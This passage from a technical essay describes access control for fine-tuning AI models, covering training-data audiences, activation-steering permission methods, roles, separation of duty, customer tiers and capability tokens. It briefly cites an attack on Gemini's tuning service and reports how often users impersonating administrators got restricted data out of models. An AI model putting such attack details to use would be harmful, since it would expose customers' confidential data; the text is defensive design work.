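so adding a document can shrink the audience but never enlarge it. Here is the rule applied to three collections of documents, each treated as one document, and four members of the hospital's staff:

| | Style guide | Cardiology notes | Psychiatry notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical director | read | read | read |
| Cardiologist | read | read | |
| Cardiac nurse | read | read | |
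| Training engineer | read | | |

If the hospital trains on all three, only the medical director may use the model. If it leaves out the psychiatry notes, the cardiologist and the nurse may use the model too. All four may use a model trained on the style guide alone, but it will have learned little beyond the hospital's preferred headings.

Bhatt and colleagues describe two ways to choose training documents. An administrator can name the intended users, and the system selects every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, the system looks for a group of people who may all read the same set of documents, and tries to maximize the number of people times the number of documents. Finding the best combination is very slow in large organizations, so their shortcut treats each existing access list as a candidate group. In the example, the style guide's list gives 4 people × 1 document = 4,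 the cardiology list gives 3 × 2 = 6, and the psychiatry list gives 1 × 3 = 3. The cardiology list has the highest score, so the system would train on the style guide and cardiology notes. Microsoft uses a version of this in Copilot Tuning, its service for customizing models on a company's own files.

The score treats all documents as equally useful, so a hospital that mainly needs psychiatric summaries should name the users itself. The rule also fixes a problem in the hospital's original access table, which let the engineer query a model trained on notes the engineer was not allowed to read. The engineer may now start the job and see test scores, but someone allowed to read the notes has to check the summaries.

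Bhatt and colleagues want a strict rule because the alternatives only make leaks less likely. A filter on the model's answers can search for names or record numbers, but it can't detect whether an answer came from a document the user isn't allowed to read. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the result, gives a mathematical guarantee. Its strength depends on a number, ε, where smaller means more private. A guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k related records, so the guarantee for a patient with twenty notes is only 20ε. According to Bhatt and colleagues, making ε small enough to protect a whole department's files would leave the model useless.

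Under so strict a rule, perhaps no ward doctor could use the model. In a real hospital, each patient's notes may have their own access list, so a model trained on 10,000 patients' notes would be open only to people allowed to read all of them. The hospital could remove identifying details and reclassify the result for wider reading, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee. Reclassifying is therefore an ordinary judgement about privacy risk, and the hospital should record it as one.

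Access lists also change after training. If the cardiac nurse moves to another department and loses access to the cardiology notes, the nurse must lose access to the model too. The service therefore has to compute U(D) from the current lists at each request, so it must keep a record of every training document for as long as the model is in use.

### Separate adapters or controls inside the model

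Training one adapter for each group of users lets the hospital follow the rule and still train on the restricted documents. It could train one adapter for the cardiology staff and another, on all three collections, for the medical director. Adapters are so small that storage is hardly a problem, but the hospital must retrain and retest each one whenever its documents change, and each learns from only part of the data. Three access lists need at most three adapters, but a hospital with hundreds of lists would struggle to maintain all its adapters.

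Some researchers have therefore tried to put the permissions inside a single model. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts these numbers in a few consistent directions. Their method, Permit, learns those directions and adjusts the activations for each permission level. If h is the list of activations and R is a matrix that picks out the important directions, then z = Rh is a much shorter list, and the model continues with

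h′ = h + αRᵀ(W_k z + b_k − z)

where W_k and b_k belong to permission level k and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The original weights don't change.

Permit was tested on about 16,000 documents from a simulated hospital system with four kinds of staff, including doctors and accountants. With no controls, two small models, Llama and Qwen, disclosed restricted information in about 97% of cases. Writing the permission rules into the instructions cut this to 9.0% for Llama and 42.2% for Qwen. Permit cut it to 0% for Llama and 2.5% for Qwen, with little or no loss in the quality of permitted answers. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama with Permit disclosed restricted information in 1.0% of cases.

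*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes AAAC, a method that needs no training. It averages a model's activations over sample questions for each department, then measures how far a new question's activations fall from the average for the user's own department. The system answers the question normally if they are close and refuses if they are far away. For questions in between, it pushes the activations toward the permitted average. In tests on invented company data, violations fell from 2.5–4.7% to 0.5–0.9%, and the success rate of attempts to impersonate another role fell from about 90% to 8–10%. Answers took 10–25% longer.

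The two sets of figures aren't comparable. Permit's test gave the model the restricted record and then asked for it, which explains the 97%. AAAC's test counted words that belonged to other departments. AAAC's headline 86.5% reduction is relative to a rate that was already low, and counting forbidden words could miss a paraphrase.

More importantly for customization, Permit was tested on information supplied with the question. Its 0% score doesn't show how it would handle a model that memorised psychiatry notes during training. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and recommend Permit as an addition to existing access control. A rate of 2.5% would also be high for a hospital that handles a thousand queries a day. The sensible arrangement is to use access lists to control who can reach the model, and a method like Permit to control how much detail each of those people gets.

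### When customers can download another model

A customer who dislikes a provider's limits can often download an open-weight model and train it without any limits. Stanford HAI adds that fine-tuning services make closed models nearly as risky as open ones, and recommends that policymakers focus less on the distinction and more on how people use the models. If so, elaborate permissions might seem to inconvenience honest customers without stopping anyone else.

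The usual reply is that the strongest models are closed. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, for example, came well behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on software tasks, so someone limited to the open model gives up a good deal of ability. The point about fine-tuning services also supports limits, because unrestricted tuning would give a criminal the stronger model without its safeguards.

How much a restriction protects people depends partly on what open models already allow. Suppose a security firm asks for a model that explains malicious code freely. If an open model already does that equally well, refusing the request protects almost nobody and loses the provider a customer. If the provider's model is much better at finding weaknesses in software, refusing does prevent some harm. The provider should therefore compare each restriction with what the best open model allows. Restrictions, like permissions,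 should have expiry dates so that the provider repeats the comparison as open models improve.

The hospital needs the same limits whether it customizes an open or a closed model. Its patients' notes are confidential in both cases, and training on harmless data can weaken the safeguards of either kind. If the hospital moved to a downloaded model, it would have to set and enforce all of these limits itself.

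## Grouping permissions into roles and customer tiers

The hospital's grant lists what the hospital may do, but somebody must still decide which of its staff may do each thing. The provider doesn't know enough about the staff to decide this well, such as who works in the records office or who resigned last week. The hospital, however, can't decide how far it may change the provider's model. So the design needs two kinds of grouping. The hospital gives each person a role, a named set of permissions that matches a job. The provider gives the whole hospital a tier, which limits what any of those roles can do.

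### Role-based access control

In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) argued that ordinary file permissions are a poor fit for most companies and government offices. Those permissions let anyone who controls a file give others access to it, as an owner can in Lampson's table. But employees mostly work with information that belongs to their employer, and a doctor who may prescribe medicine can't pass that right to a nurse. In role-based access control, an administrator decides which permissions each role carries and who holds each role, and users can't pass their permissions on.

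Ferraiolo and Kuhn reduced this to three rules. Write AR(s) for the role that subject s is using at the moment, RA(s) for the roles s is entitled to use, and TA(r) for the transactions open to role r. Then:

1. s can execute a transaction only if AR(s) isn't empty, so everyone acts in some role.
2. AR(s) ⊆ RA(s), so nobody can take on a role they don't hold.
3. s can execute transaction t only if t ∈ TA(AR(s)), so the role has to include that transaction.

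A transaction here is a procedure tied to particular data. A bank teller and an accounting supervisor may need to read and write the same fields, but the teller enters deposits and the supervisor enters corrections. Training an adapter on the discharge notes is also a transaction, which is why the hospital could give the engineer "train on" permission in its table without "read".

Holding the right role is necessary under these rules but doesn't guarantee access. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a trainee supervisor who has the supervisor's role but may use only part of it. A customer's tier can restrict a role in the same way.

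Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, worked the idea out as a family of four models. The basic one has users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions, and two assignment relations:

UA ⊆ U × R and PA ⊆ P × R

UA is a list of pairs matching people to roles, and PA is a list of pairs matching permissions to roles. A session is one person's spell of work, during which they switch on some or all of their roles. If roles(s) is the set switched on in session s, the session has the permissions

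perms(s) = ⋃ {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}, taken over every r in roles(s)

An engineer who also administers accounts can leave the administrator role inactive while tuning a model, so a faulty script in that session can't change anyone's permissions.

Keeping two lists helps because they change at different speeds. Sandhu and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organizations in which a role's permissions changed more slowly than its membership. When the hospital's engineer resigns, an administrator deletes one pair from UA instead of searching through every model and dataset. Assigning people to roles also takes less technical skill than composing the roles, so a security specialist can write PA once and a department manager can maintain UA.

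The hospital might use four roles:

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Records officer | Read and upload the discharge notes |
| Training engineer | Train on the notes, set hyperparameters, see averaged metrics and test scores |
| Clinical reviewer | Read the notes, query a model under test, approve or reject it |
| Release manager | Deploy an approved model, withdraw it |

The ward software also needs a permission to query the deployed model. Sandhu and colleagues treat users as human beings for simplicity but note that the concept extends to machines, so the software can have its own small role.

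The other three models add role hierarchies, constraints, or both. In a hierarchy, a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it, so a physician might inherit all of a health-care provider's permissions. Like grants of permissions, hierarchies are only partial orders. Inheritance can be unwanted; for example, engineers may not want their supervisor using half-finished models. Sandhu and colleagues suggest putting the permissions for those models in a private role that no other role inherits.

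Constraints limit which combinations of people, roles and permissions an administrator may set up. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined all of these parts in one specification. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the specification became an American industry standard in 2004.

### Separation of duty

If the engineer could also approve and deploy models, one person's mistake or sabotage could affect every ward. Separation of duty is the rule that no single person may complete every step of a sensitive operation. Accountants relied on it long before computers, and Clark and Wilson made it central to their 1987 model of commercial security. Their model specifies which procedures each person may run and on which data, and it enforces separation person by person. Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed out that roles make the rule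 easier to state, since many employees do the same job and need the same access.

Static separation of duty restricts who may hold which roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues define each restriction as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and nobody may hold n or more of them. In symbols, for every subset t of rs with at least n roles,

⋂ assigned_users(r), taken over every r in t, = ∅

If rs contains all four hospital roles and n is 2, the hospital needs at least four people. If n is 3, it needs only two, but the training engineer could then also be the release manager. It's better to constrain only the pairs that matter, ({training engineer, clinical reviewer}, 2) and ({training engineer, release manager}, 2). Two people can then fill all four roles. One trains, and the other reviews, releases and looks after the records, which a reviewer has to read anyway.

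A role hierarchy can undo this separation if, for example, the hospital creates a "head of AI" role that inherits from both the training engineer and the release manager. Sandhu and colleagues thought in 1996 that some organizations might accept such an exception. Under the 2001 proposal, the constraint applies to inherited roles as well as assigned ones, so nobody could hold the new role while it was in force.

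Static separation may be too rigid for a hospital with two engineers who ought to review each other's models. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles and restricts how they use them, but the term covers two different rules. In the 2001 proposal, nobody may have n or more roles from the set switched on at once. An engineer could therefore train a model in the morning, switch roles at lunch and approve it in the afternoon. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 version stops this, because it forbids people to authorize payments that they initiated themselves. The equivalent for models is

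u may approve m only if u ∉ trainers(m)

where trainers(m) should include everyone who trained any earlier checkpoint that m came from. The service has to record names as well as roles to enforce this, but it is the version that a provider should offer.

Both kinds of separation fail if one person has two accounts, as Sandhu and colleagues warned. They also left the order of operations out of their access control model. Roles can ensure that two different people test and deploy a model, but a separate check must ensure that the test comes first.

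### Tiers for whole organizations

Separation of duty helps protect a customer such as a hospital from its own staff, but it does much less to protect the provider from the customer. It works only as long as colleagues don't conspire, and a criminal front company might consist of three people working together. A provider should therefore judge each tier as if one person held every role in the customer's organization.

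The attack on Gemini needed both detailed loss values and a tiny learning rate. Giving one permission to a customer's engineer and the other to its analyst would not prevent it, since they can share what they learn. The provider has to separate these permissions by tier, so that no customer has both.

The five tiers below are an illustration and don't describe any provider's actual scheme. Each row adds to the rows above it.

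| Tier | Weights | Data and graders | Hyperparameters | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts and settings | Query the provider's models | No training data | None | Answers only |
| 2. Guided tuning | Train an adapter on listed models; the provider keeps it | Up to 5,000 screened examples | Up to five passes; the rest fixed | Test scores; one average loss per job |
| 3. Adjustable tuning | Continue from own checkpoints; download adapters but no merged models | Up to 100,000 screened examples; preference pairs; graders that run on the provider's machines | Up to ten passes; learning rate, batch size and adapter size within set ranges | Loss at each step, averaged over many examples |
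| 4. Programmable training | Full fine-tuning; early checkpoints; the provider keeps the full models | The provider's own data mixed in; graders on the customer's machines | Own loss function and training loop | Loss for each example; token probabilities |
| 5. Custody of weights | Download the full model | No limit | No limit | Everything, including internal activations |

A tier 3 customer can adjust training, but the provider can still read the data and graders and work out roughly what the training rewards. A tier 4 customer may reverse the sign of the loss without the provider knowing, and has both ingredients of the Gemini attack. A provider should open this tier only to customers it would trust with some knowledge of the base model. Tier 5 differs in kind because the provider cannot monitor how the customer uses the weights or take them back.

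The tiers still form a ladder, so they can't fit both the hospital and the security firm exactly. The hospital needs tier 3 to download its adapter, and the firm needs tier 4 to run a grader on its own machines, which puts it in the same tier as customers who write their own loss functions.

The solution is for the provider to treat the tier as an upper limit and grant only the permissions within it that the customer's task requires. The firm gets tier 4's scrutiny because of its grader, but it doesn't get tier 4's training loop. If the provider instead started with the full tier and removed what the firm doesn't need, the firm would have the same permissions today but would automatically receive anything later added to tier 4, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. If many customers need tier 4 only for the same single permission, that permission is probably in the wrong tier.

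### Combining the limits

A request should succeed only if every limit allows it. For a person u in organization o, working with base model b in session s, the permissions in effect are

E = T(o) ∩ R(u) ∩ M(b) ∩ S(s)

where T(o) is what the provider has granted the organization within its tier, R(u) is everything that the person's roles allow, M(b) is what the provider permits on that base model, and S(s) is what is switched on in the session. Sandhu and colleagues proposed a similar rule for systems that combine roles with other kinds of access control, in which access requires the approval of all of them.

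For example, the rule applies when the engineer at the hospital, a tier 3 customer, chooses a new base model that the provider is still cautious about.

| Request | Hospital's grant | Engineer's roles | Base model | Session | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an adapter | yes | yes | yes | on | Allowed |
| Supply a grader | no | yes | yes | on | Refused |
| Upload notes | yes | no | yes | on | Refused |
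| Download the adapter | yes | yes | no | on | Refused |
| Continue from an old checkpoint | yes | yes | yes | off | Refused |
| Number of passes | up to 10 | up to 10 | up to 8 | up to 3 | Up to 3 |

Each refusal has a different cause and remedy, so an error message should name the limit that blocked the request. Only the provider can add graders to the grant, and only the hospital's administrator can change the engineer's roles. The engineer can download the adapter by choosing an older base model, and can switch on old checkpoints without asking anyone.

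The row for uploading notes shows a session with a permission that the engineer's roles no longer allow. This should never happen, but the hospital removed the permission after the engineer had opened the session. A service that checked only the session would keep accepting notes until the engineer logged off.

For numerical settings, the intersection is the range that all the limits allow, and it can be empty. If a base model has a minimum learning rate of 0.0001 and a customer's grant has a maximum of 0.00005, the customer can't run any job on that model. The provider should check for such conflicts when it sets the limits, before they cause customers' jobs to fail.

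A person who holds several roles gets the union of their permissions, so adding a role never takes permissions away. The four limits combine by intersection, which means a request must satisfy all of them. A provider can therefore add a fifth limit later, such as an emergency freeze on one base model, without rewriting anybody's role. OpenAI combines permissions in both ways. In its dashboard, a person has the union of their roles' permissions, but a request made with an API key (a secret string that identifies a program) works only if both the key and one of the user's project roles allow it.

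### Roles and tiers in current services

Microsoft's Foundry separates the people who may train a model from those who may deploy it. It divides operations into a data plane, where people build with models, and a control plane, where they manage resources. The Foundry User role covers the data plane. Deploying a tuned model belongs to the control plane and needs the Foundry Account Owner role, which doesn't allow building. The hospital could make its engineer a Foundry User and its release manager a Foundry Account Owner. The Foundry Owner role allows both, so a hospital that wants the separation should leave it unassigned.

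The Account Owner and Foundry User roles are less separate than they look, because an Account Owner can assign the Foundry User role to anyone, including themselves. The remedy, which Sandhu and colleagues described in 1996, is to make administrative and ordinary roles mutually exclusive, so that administrators can grant permissions but never use them.

Account keys are a bigger problem because they bypass roles. Foundry's roles apply to people who sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, but a program that presents an account key gets full access whatever its owner's role. Sandhu and colleagues had warned that a system can't enforce separation if two different permissions allow the same operation. Microsoft recommends Entra ID because keys give full access, but its sample custom role, meant only for building agents, includes an operation called "listkeys", which appears to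 let the holder fetch the account's keys. Unless the hospital has turned key access off, anyone with that role could probably use a key to exceed the role's limits.

Microsoft also lets a customer restrict which models each of its departments may use. In its example, a fictional company, Contoso, bars its finance and risk group from using preview models. Roles don't affect this limit, so it works much like M(b) in the intersection rule, except that the customer sets it.

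Tinker gives people one role in the organization and another in each project. Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions* lists three project roles:

- Managers control membership and can delete models.
- Members can train models and save checkpoints.
- Samplers can only query finished models.

Tinker saves the weights used for queries separately from the training state that a later job would need. A Sampler can't see the training state or the list of training runs, so the role suits the hospital's ward software. Organizations also have a Billing Admin, who can pay invoices without seeing any project.

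Under the intersection rule, a request that involves two projects needs permission in both. To start a job in project B from a checkpoint in project A, the engineer must be allowed to train in B and to read the checkpoint in A. When someone has more than one role within a single project, the most permissive role applies. If the hospital makes the engineer a Member but also puts them on a team of Managers, the engineer has a Manager's permissions.

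Tinker's defaults would not suit the hospital. Work not assigned to a project goes into a Default project, where everyone in the organization starts as a Member and can read everything. Users can also copy checkpoints between any two projects where they are Members. An engineer could therefore copy a model trained on psychiatry notes from a restricted project into the Default one, where the whole hospital could query it. The copy has no link to the original, so later changes to the restricted project don't affect it. The hospital should make the Default project read-only before it uploads anything, which would keep out both unassigned work and copied checkpoints.

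Thinking Machines Lab also offers single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their existing work accounts. This makes second accounts harder to create, but only if the hospital's directory is accurate. *Roles & permissions (RBAC)* describes the same two layers of organization and project roles at Together AI, another tuning service, which is still extending them across its products.

OpenAI makes fine-tuning a separate permission, so an administrator can leave it out of a custom role. The preset roles are less carefully designed. The organization reader role lets users create fine-tuning jobs and upload files, so a hospital that gave it to an auditor because of its name would also let the auditor start training models. Role changes can take up to 30 minutes to take effect, which is a long delay when an administrator needs to remove a dismissed employee's access.

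Tiers for whole organizations are also common, but they mostly depend on how much the customer pays. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS dated May 2026, and found that all four control access by organization, project or key. OpenAI had a free tier and five paid ones, which customers reached by paying $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth allowed 4,000. Such tiers are a sensible way to limit unpaid bills and overloaded servers. They are a poor guide to who should be allowed to write a loss function, because a criminal can easily pay $1,000 and a graduate student may not be able to.

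Google came closer to restricting particular models by requiring customers' explicit consent before they used some advanced ones. Ansari rated access control as deployable now, but the rating means only that a commercial version exists, not that it would withstand an attack. Ansari also observed that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive. Roles and tiers are platform controls, so a customer can't remove them by fine-tuning a model.

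### When roles multiply

A provider that tries to express everything as a role will soon have too many roles, a problem security engineers call role explosion. If it creates one for every combination of tier, job and class of data, such as "tier 3 training engineer for psychiatry notes", then five tiers, four jobs and six classes of data make 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 roles, and a seventh class would add 20 more. Sandhu and colleagues wrote in 1996 that large systems could have hundreds or thousands of roles, and that managing them was a formidable task.

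The intersection rule removes one of the three factors. Because the service checks the tier separately, the provider needs five tiers and 4 × 6 = 24 roles, or 29 definitions in all. To remove the data classes as well, it can use attribute-based access control, which decides each request from facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. A rule for the hospital might be:

u may train on d if job(u) = training engineer, class(d) ∈ cleared(u), and today ≤ end_date(u)

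The provider now maintains 15 definitions (five tiers, four jobs and six data labels), plus a few rules like this one. A seventh class of data needs only one new label. The end date also takes effect automatically, which suits contractors and permissions with a 90-day limit. Bhatt and colleagues' rule for who may use a tuned model works similarly, because the service computes permission from the current access lists at each request.

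The drawback of attributes is that nobody can simply look up who has access. With roles, a reviewer can see who can train on the psychiatry notes by finding the roles with that permission and listing their members. Even this isn't always possible, because Ferraiolo and colleagues made listing a role's permissions optional after finding that many well-accepted products couldn't do it. With attributes, the service has to apply the rules to every person. A full list for 300 employees, six classes of data and four operations requires 7,200 checks, and some of the results may change when an end date passes.

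Anyone who can edit an attribute that the access rules depend on can also grant access. A personnel clerk who corrects the department on an employee's record may give that employee access to the psychiatry notes without knowing the model exists. Saltzer and Schroeder's question of whether O'Hara could change who has rights to a file now applies to the hospital's staff database. The hospital has to protect these attributes as carefully as the permissions themselves.

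Al-Kahtani and Sandhu (2002) proposed a compromise in *A Model for Attribute-Based User-Role Assignment*, where attributes determine which roles a person holds. For model customization, jobs seem to work best as roles, because they are few and change slowly, and data classes and end dates seem to work best as attributes. The service can recalculate all 7,200 answers every night and send the reviewer only those that changed since the day before.

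## Issuing permissions as capabilities

Roles and tiers determine what the hospital's engineer may do, but a program carries out the training job that the engineer submits. The program runs on the provider's machines, where it reads the discharge notes, loads the base model and writes checkpoints. The provider must decide whose permissions it uses. It could run under the training service's own identity, which may have access to every customer's files. Or the provider could give it capabilities, which are tokens that each name one object and authorize stated operations on it.

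Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Every computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records the permitted uses, such as R for reading or RW for reading and writing. It also records whether the computation owns the object and may therefore delete it or share it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list. The hospital's job might have this one:

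| Position | Object | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | Read |
| 2 | Discharge notes | Read |
| 3 | Output folder | Write |

The program can request to read item 2, but it cannot request the security firm's malware reports because nothing in its list points to them.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The best-known argument for capabilities is a "nearly true story" that Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

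1. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates users' code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Staff wanted statistics on which language features people used. They made the compiler write these to a file in SYSX called STAT, and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
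4. A user ran the compiler and named the BILL file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The compiler had permission to write there, so the system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, even though it only needed to write to STAT. Programmers now call this a confused deputy problem, in which a caller tricks a program into using its wider permissions on the caller's behalf.

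Hardy could not find a good place to add a check. The compiler could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually let programs choose between their own permissions and the caller's before opening a file. That fixed the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two sets of permissions.

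*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes permissions like the compiler's as "ambient authority" because a program exercises them without selecting them. In a capability system, the compiler would hold one token for STAT, and the user would pass the compiler another for the debugging file. A user with no token for BILL could not name it as the destination.

### The same failure in a training service

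Suppose a training service can read every customer's storage and accepts a dataset path from anyone who submits a job. A dishonest analyst at the security firm learns the path of the hospital's notes and submits it. The service confirms that the analyst's account is genuine and that the analyst's role and the firm's tier allow training. It then requests the file under its own identity, and the storage system returns it because the training service is allowed to read everything. The firm then has an adapter trained on the hospital's patient notes and can query it for whatever it has memorised.

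*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the failure precisely. For a user U, a deputy D, an object o and a right r, it occurs when

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), and D exercises r on o as a consequence of U's request

Here o is the discharge notes and r is the right to read them. A stricter login would not help, since the service already knew who the analyst was. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that knowing which AI agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a particular person or task.

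The service could also check whether the analyst may use the file at that path. This would stop the attack, but the service would have to check every path a customer can supply, including those for validation data and output, and missing one would allow the attack. Somebody might also replace the file after the check, while the job waits in the queue. The service cannot run the job with the caller's permissions either. The hospital's engineer may train on the notes but not read them, so the storage system would refuse a program running as the engineer. Like Tymshare's compiler, the service needs some permissions that its caller lacks.

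With capabilities, the training program reads storage using a token for one dataset instead of its own identity. The analyst can still type the hospital's path, but the read fails because the firm's job has no token for that file. The provider must also remove the service's general right to read customers' storage, or a bug could make the program use its own identity again.

Amazon's Bedrock partly follows this approach. In AWS's *Create a service role for model customization*, the customer creates a role that can access only named storage areas for training data, validation data and output, and Bedrock uses that role to run the job. The customer can add conditions that restrict the role to customization jobs from its own account, so another customer's job can't use it. These conditions are optional in the setup instructions, but AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends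 them. The role also allows more access than a single job needs. If the hospital keeps its style guide and psychiatry notes in the same storage area, a job meant for one can read the other unless the hospital restricts the role to a folder.

Tokens don't protect data if a program uses the wrong one. A machine that runs jobs for both customers holds tokens for both datasets. If it tries each token until one works, the firm's job can read the hospital's notes again. Miller and colleagues give a similar warning about trying every key on a ring. Running each job in a separate process with only its own tokens avoids the problem.

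### Delegation, confinement and revocation

Access lists store Lampson's access table by column, and capabilities store the same information by row. Miller and colleagues argue that the two kinds of system differ in how permissions change, which the table doesn't show because it is a snapshot. In every access-list system they knew of, the lists named user accounts, because somebody has to keep the names up to date. Such a list can't easily include a training job that exists for two hours. With capabilities, a program can start a helper and pass it one permission without anyone editing a list.

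This compares capability systems at their best with access lists as people usually deploy them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Lampson's own design allowed individual programs as subjects. Cloud services can also create temporary identities automatically, so the practical difference is probably smaller now than in 2003.

A more serious objection is that anyone who holds a capability can pass it on, so the system can't confine it. Miller and colleagues examine an attack that Boebert published in 1984, in which Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. To keep him from leaking secrets, Bob is allowed to read low-level memory but not write to it. Alice has a capability to write to that memory, and she stores a copy of it there. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to write secrets where Alice can read them.

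The attack works only if programs can copy capabilities wherever they can copy data. Most capability operating systems, including KeyKOS, keep the two apart. If Bob's permission covers only data, he can't get a working capability from the memory. In these systems, Alice also needs a capability to reach Bob before she can pass him anything.

A token that a training service sends over a network is a string of bits, so any program that can send data can send the token too. Miller and colleagues accept that these methods can't confine capabilities that work like copyable keys. A provider has to restrict the use of a copied token in some other way, such as tying the token to one machine.

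The third objection is that nobody can take a capability back from its holder. Miller and colleagues answer with a method that Redell described in 1974. To give Bob revocable access to a file, Alice creates an intermediary that passes his requests on to the file. She gives Bob a capability for the intermediary and keeps the power to switch it off. When she does, Bob and anyone he shared the capability with still have it, but it no longer gives them access to the file.

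### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a cloud-service token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. The token uses HMAC, a message authentication code that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the right code without the key, and the code doesn't reveal the key.

The service that issues the token has a secret root key K. It gives the token an identifier, id, and computes a signature s₀. Each restriction, which Birgisson and colleagues call a caveat, produces a new signature with the previous one as its key:

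s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "dataset = discharge notes")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "passes ≤ 3")

The finished token contains the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. Its holder can add an expiry time by computing s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 18:00") and replacing s₂ with s₃. But the holder can't remove the limit on passes or change it to ten without s₁, which can't be computed from s₂. The service has K, so it can recompute the chain and reject a token whose last signature doesn't match.

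A request succeeds only if it meets every restriction on the token, so adding "passes ≤ 10" later has no effect if the token already has a lower limit. Anyone who has a less restricted version can still use it, so the sender has to add any new restrictions before passing the token on.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. For example, the hospital could make a deployment token valid only with proof that a clinical reviewer has approved the model. The restriction contains two encrypted copies of a new key, one for the hospital's approval service and one for the provider. After confirming the approval, the hospital's service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which can expire within minutes. The release manager then presents the deployment token and the second macaroon to the provider.

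Macaroons are fast because they use HMACs, which took 2.8 microseconds each in Birgisson and colleagues' measurements, compared with 458 for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method. But checking a macaroon requires the root key, which can also create new ones, so only the issuer can safely do it. A training service with separate systems for storage, scheduling and deployment would have to send every token to one place for checking. Public-key tokens avoid this because each system can check them without being able to create them. *CAPMAS* (2026) mentions one such alternative, Biscuit. As with macaroons, holders can narrow a Biscuit token without contacting the issuer.

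Fly.io, a cloud-hosting company, reported in *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025) that its customers rarely used the ability to narrow their tokens, though its own engineers relied on it heavily. The engineers narrow tokens to particular machines, so an attacker who takes over one machine gets only the tokens used there. A provider should therefore narrow job tokens itself rather than expect the hospital to do it.

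### A token for one training job

The provider could issue the hospital's job this token, signed with a public-key method:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | The machine running the job, identified by its public key |
| Operation | Train one adapter, once |
| Base model | One exact version |
| Dataset | Hash of the approved discharge notes |
| Hyperparameters | Up to three passes; learning-rate multiplier from 0.5 to 1; adapter size 4 or 8 |
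| Output location | One new folder, write only |
| Expiry | Five minutes, renewable for up to eight hours |
| Onward delegation | None |
| Record | Number of the decision that authorized the job |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file gives a different hash. A path identifies only a location, and somebody could replace the file there after the review. The hash shows that the notes are the same ones the provider checked, but not that they are suitable for training.

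To enforce the ban on onward delegation, the token has to state it and the machine has to sign each request with its private key, so that a copy of the token is useless without that key. The machine could still fetch data and pass it to another program, which no token can prevent.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, use similar tokens to control AI agents. When one agent delegates to another, the operation a and resource r must stay the same, while the number of calls b, the expiry e and the number of further delegations d may only shrink:

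a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A token with d = 0 can't be used to create another. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also warn that limiting the operation is not enough if an attacker controls its details, such as the recipient of an otherwise legitimate payment. AgentCap therefore checks where those details came from. The job token avoids most of this problem by fixing the dataset and output location in advance.

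The hospital's job would go through these stages, each with a token of its own:

1. Upload. The records officer gets permission to write one file. The storage system computes the file's hash and blocks further changes.
2. Authorization. The engineer requests a job with that hash. The provider's permission service checks the hospital's grant, the engineer's roles, the base model and the session, then sends the job token directly to the training machine. The engineer never receives it, because its holder can read the notes.
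3. Training. The machine presents the token to load the model, read the notes and save checkpoints. The storage system refuses any other dataset, and the training service refuses a fourth pass.
4. Evaluation. A testing program gets a new token to query the finished model, which it identifies by hash, and to record the scores. It can't train the model. A clinical reviewer with the right to read the notes checks sample summaries and approves that exact version.
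5. Deployment. The release manager's token works only with proof of the test results and of approval by someone who didn't train the model. The ward software then gets a token to query this version and no other.

Unlike roles, these tokens also enforce the order of the stages. The release manager can't deploy the model early, because the necessary proofs don't exist until the tests and review are complete. If the engineer retrains the model afterwards, its hash changes and the old proofs no longer apply.

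### Taking a token back

Suppose the hospital dismisses its engineer while a job is running. How long the job's token keeps working depends on how the provider revokes it:

| Method | Longest delay | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary that handles every request | Until the next request | If it fails, every job stops |
| Short lifetime, with no further checks | The token's remaining lifetime | Frequent renewal |
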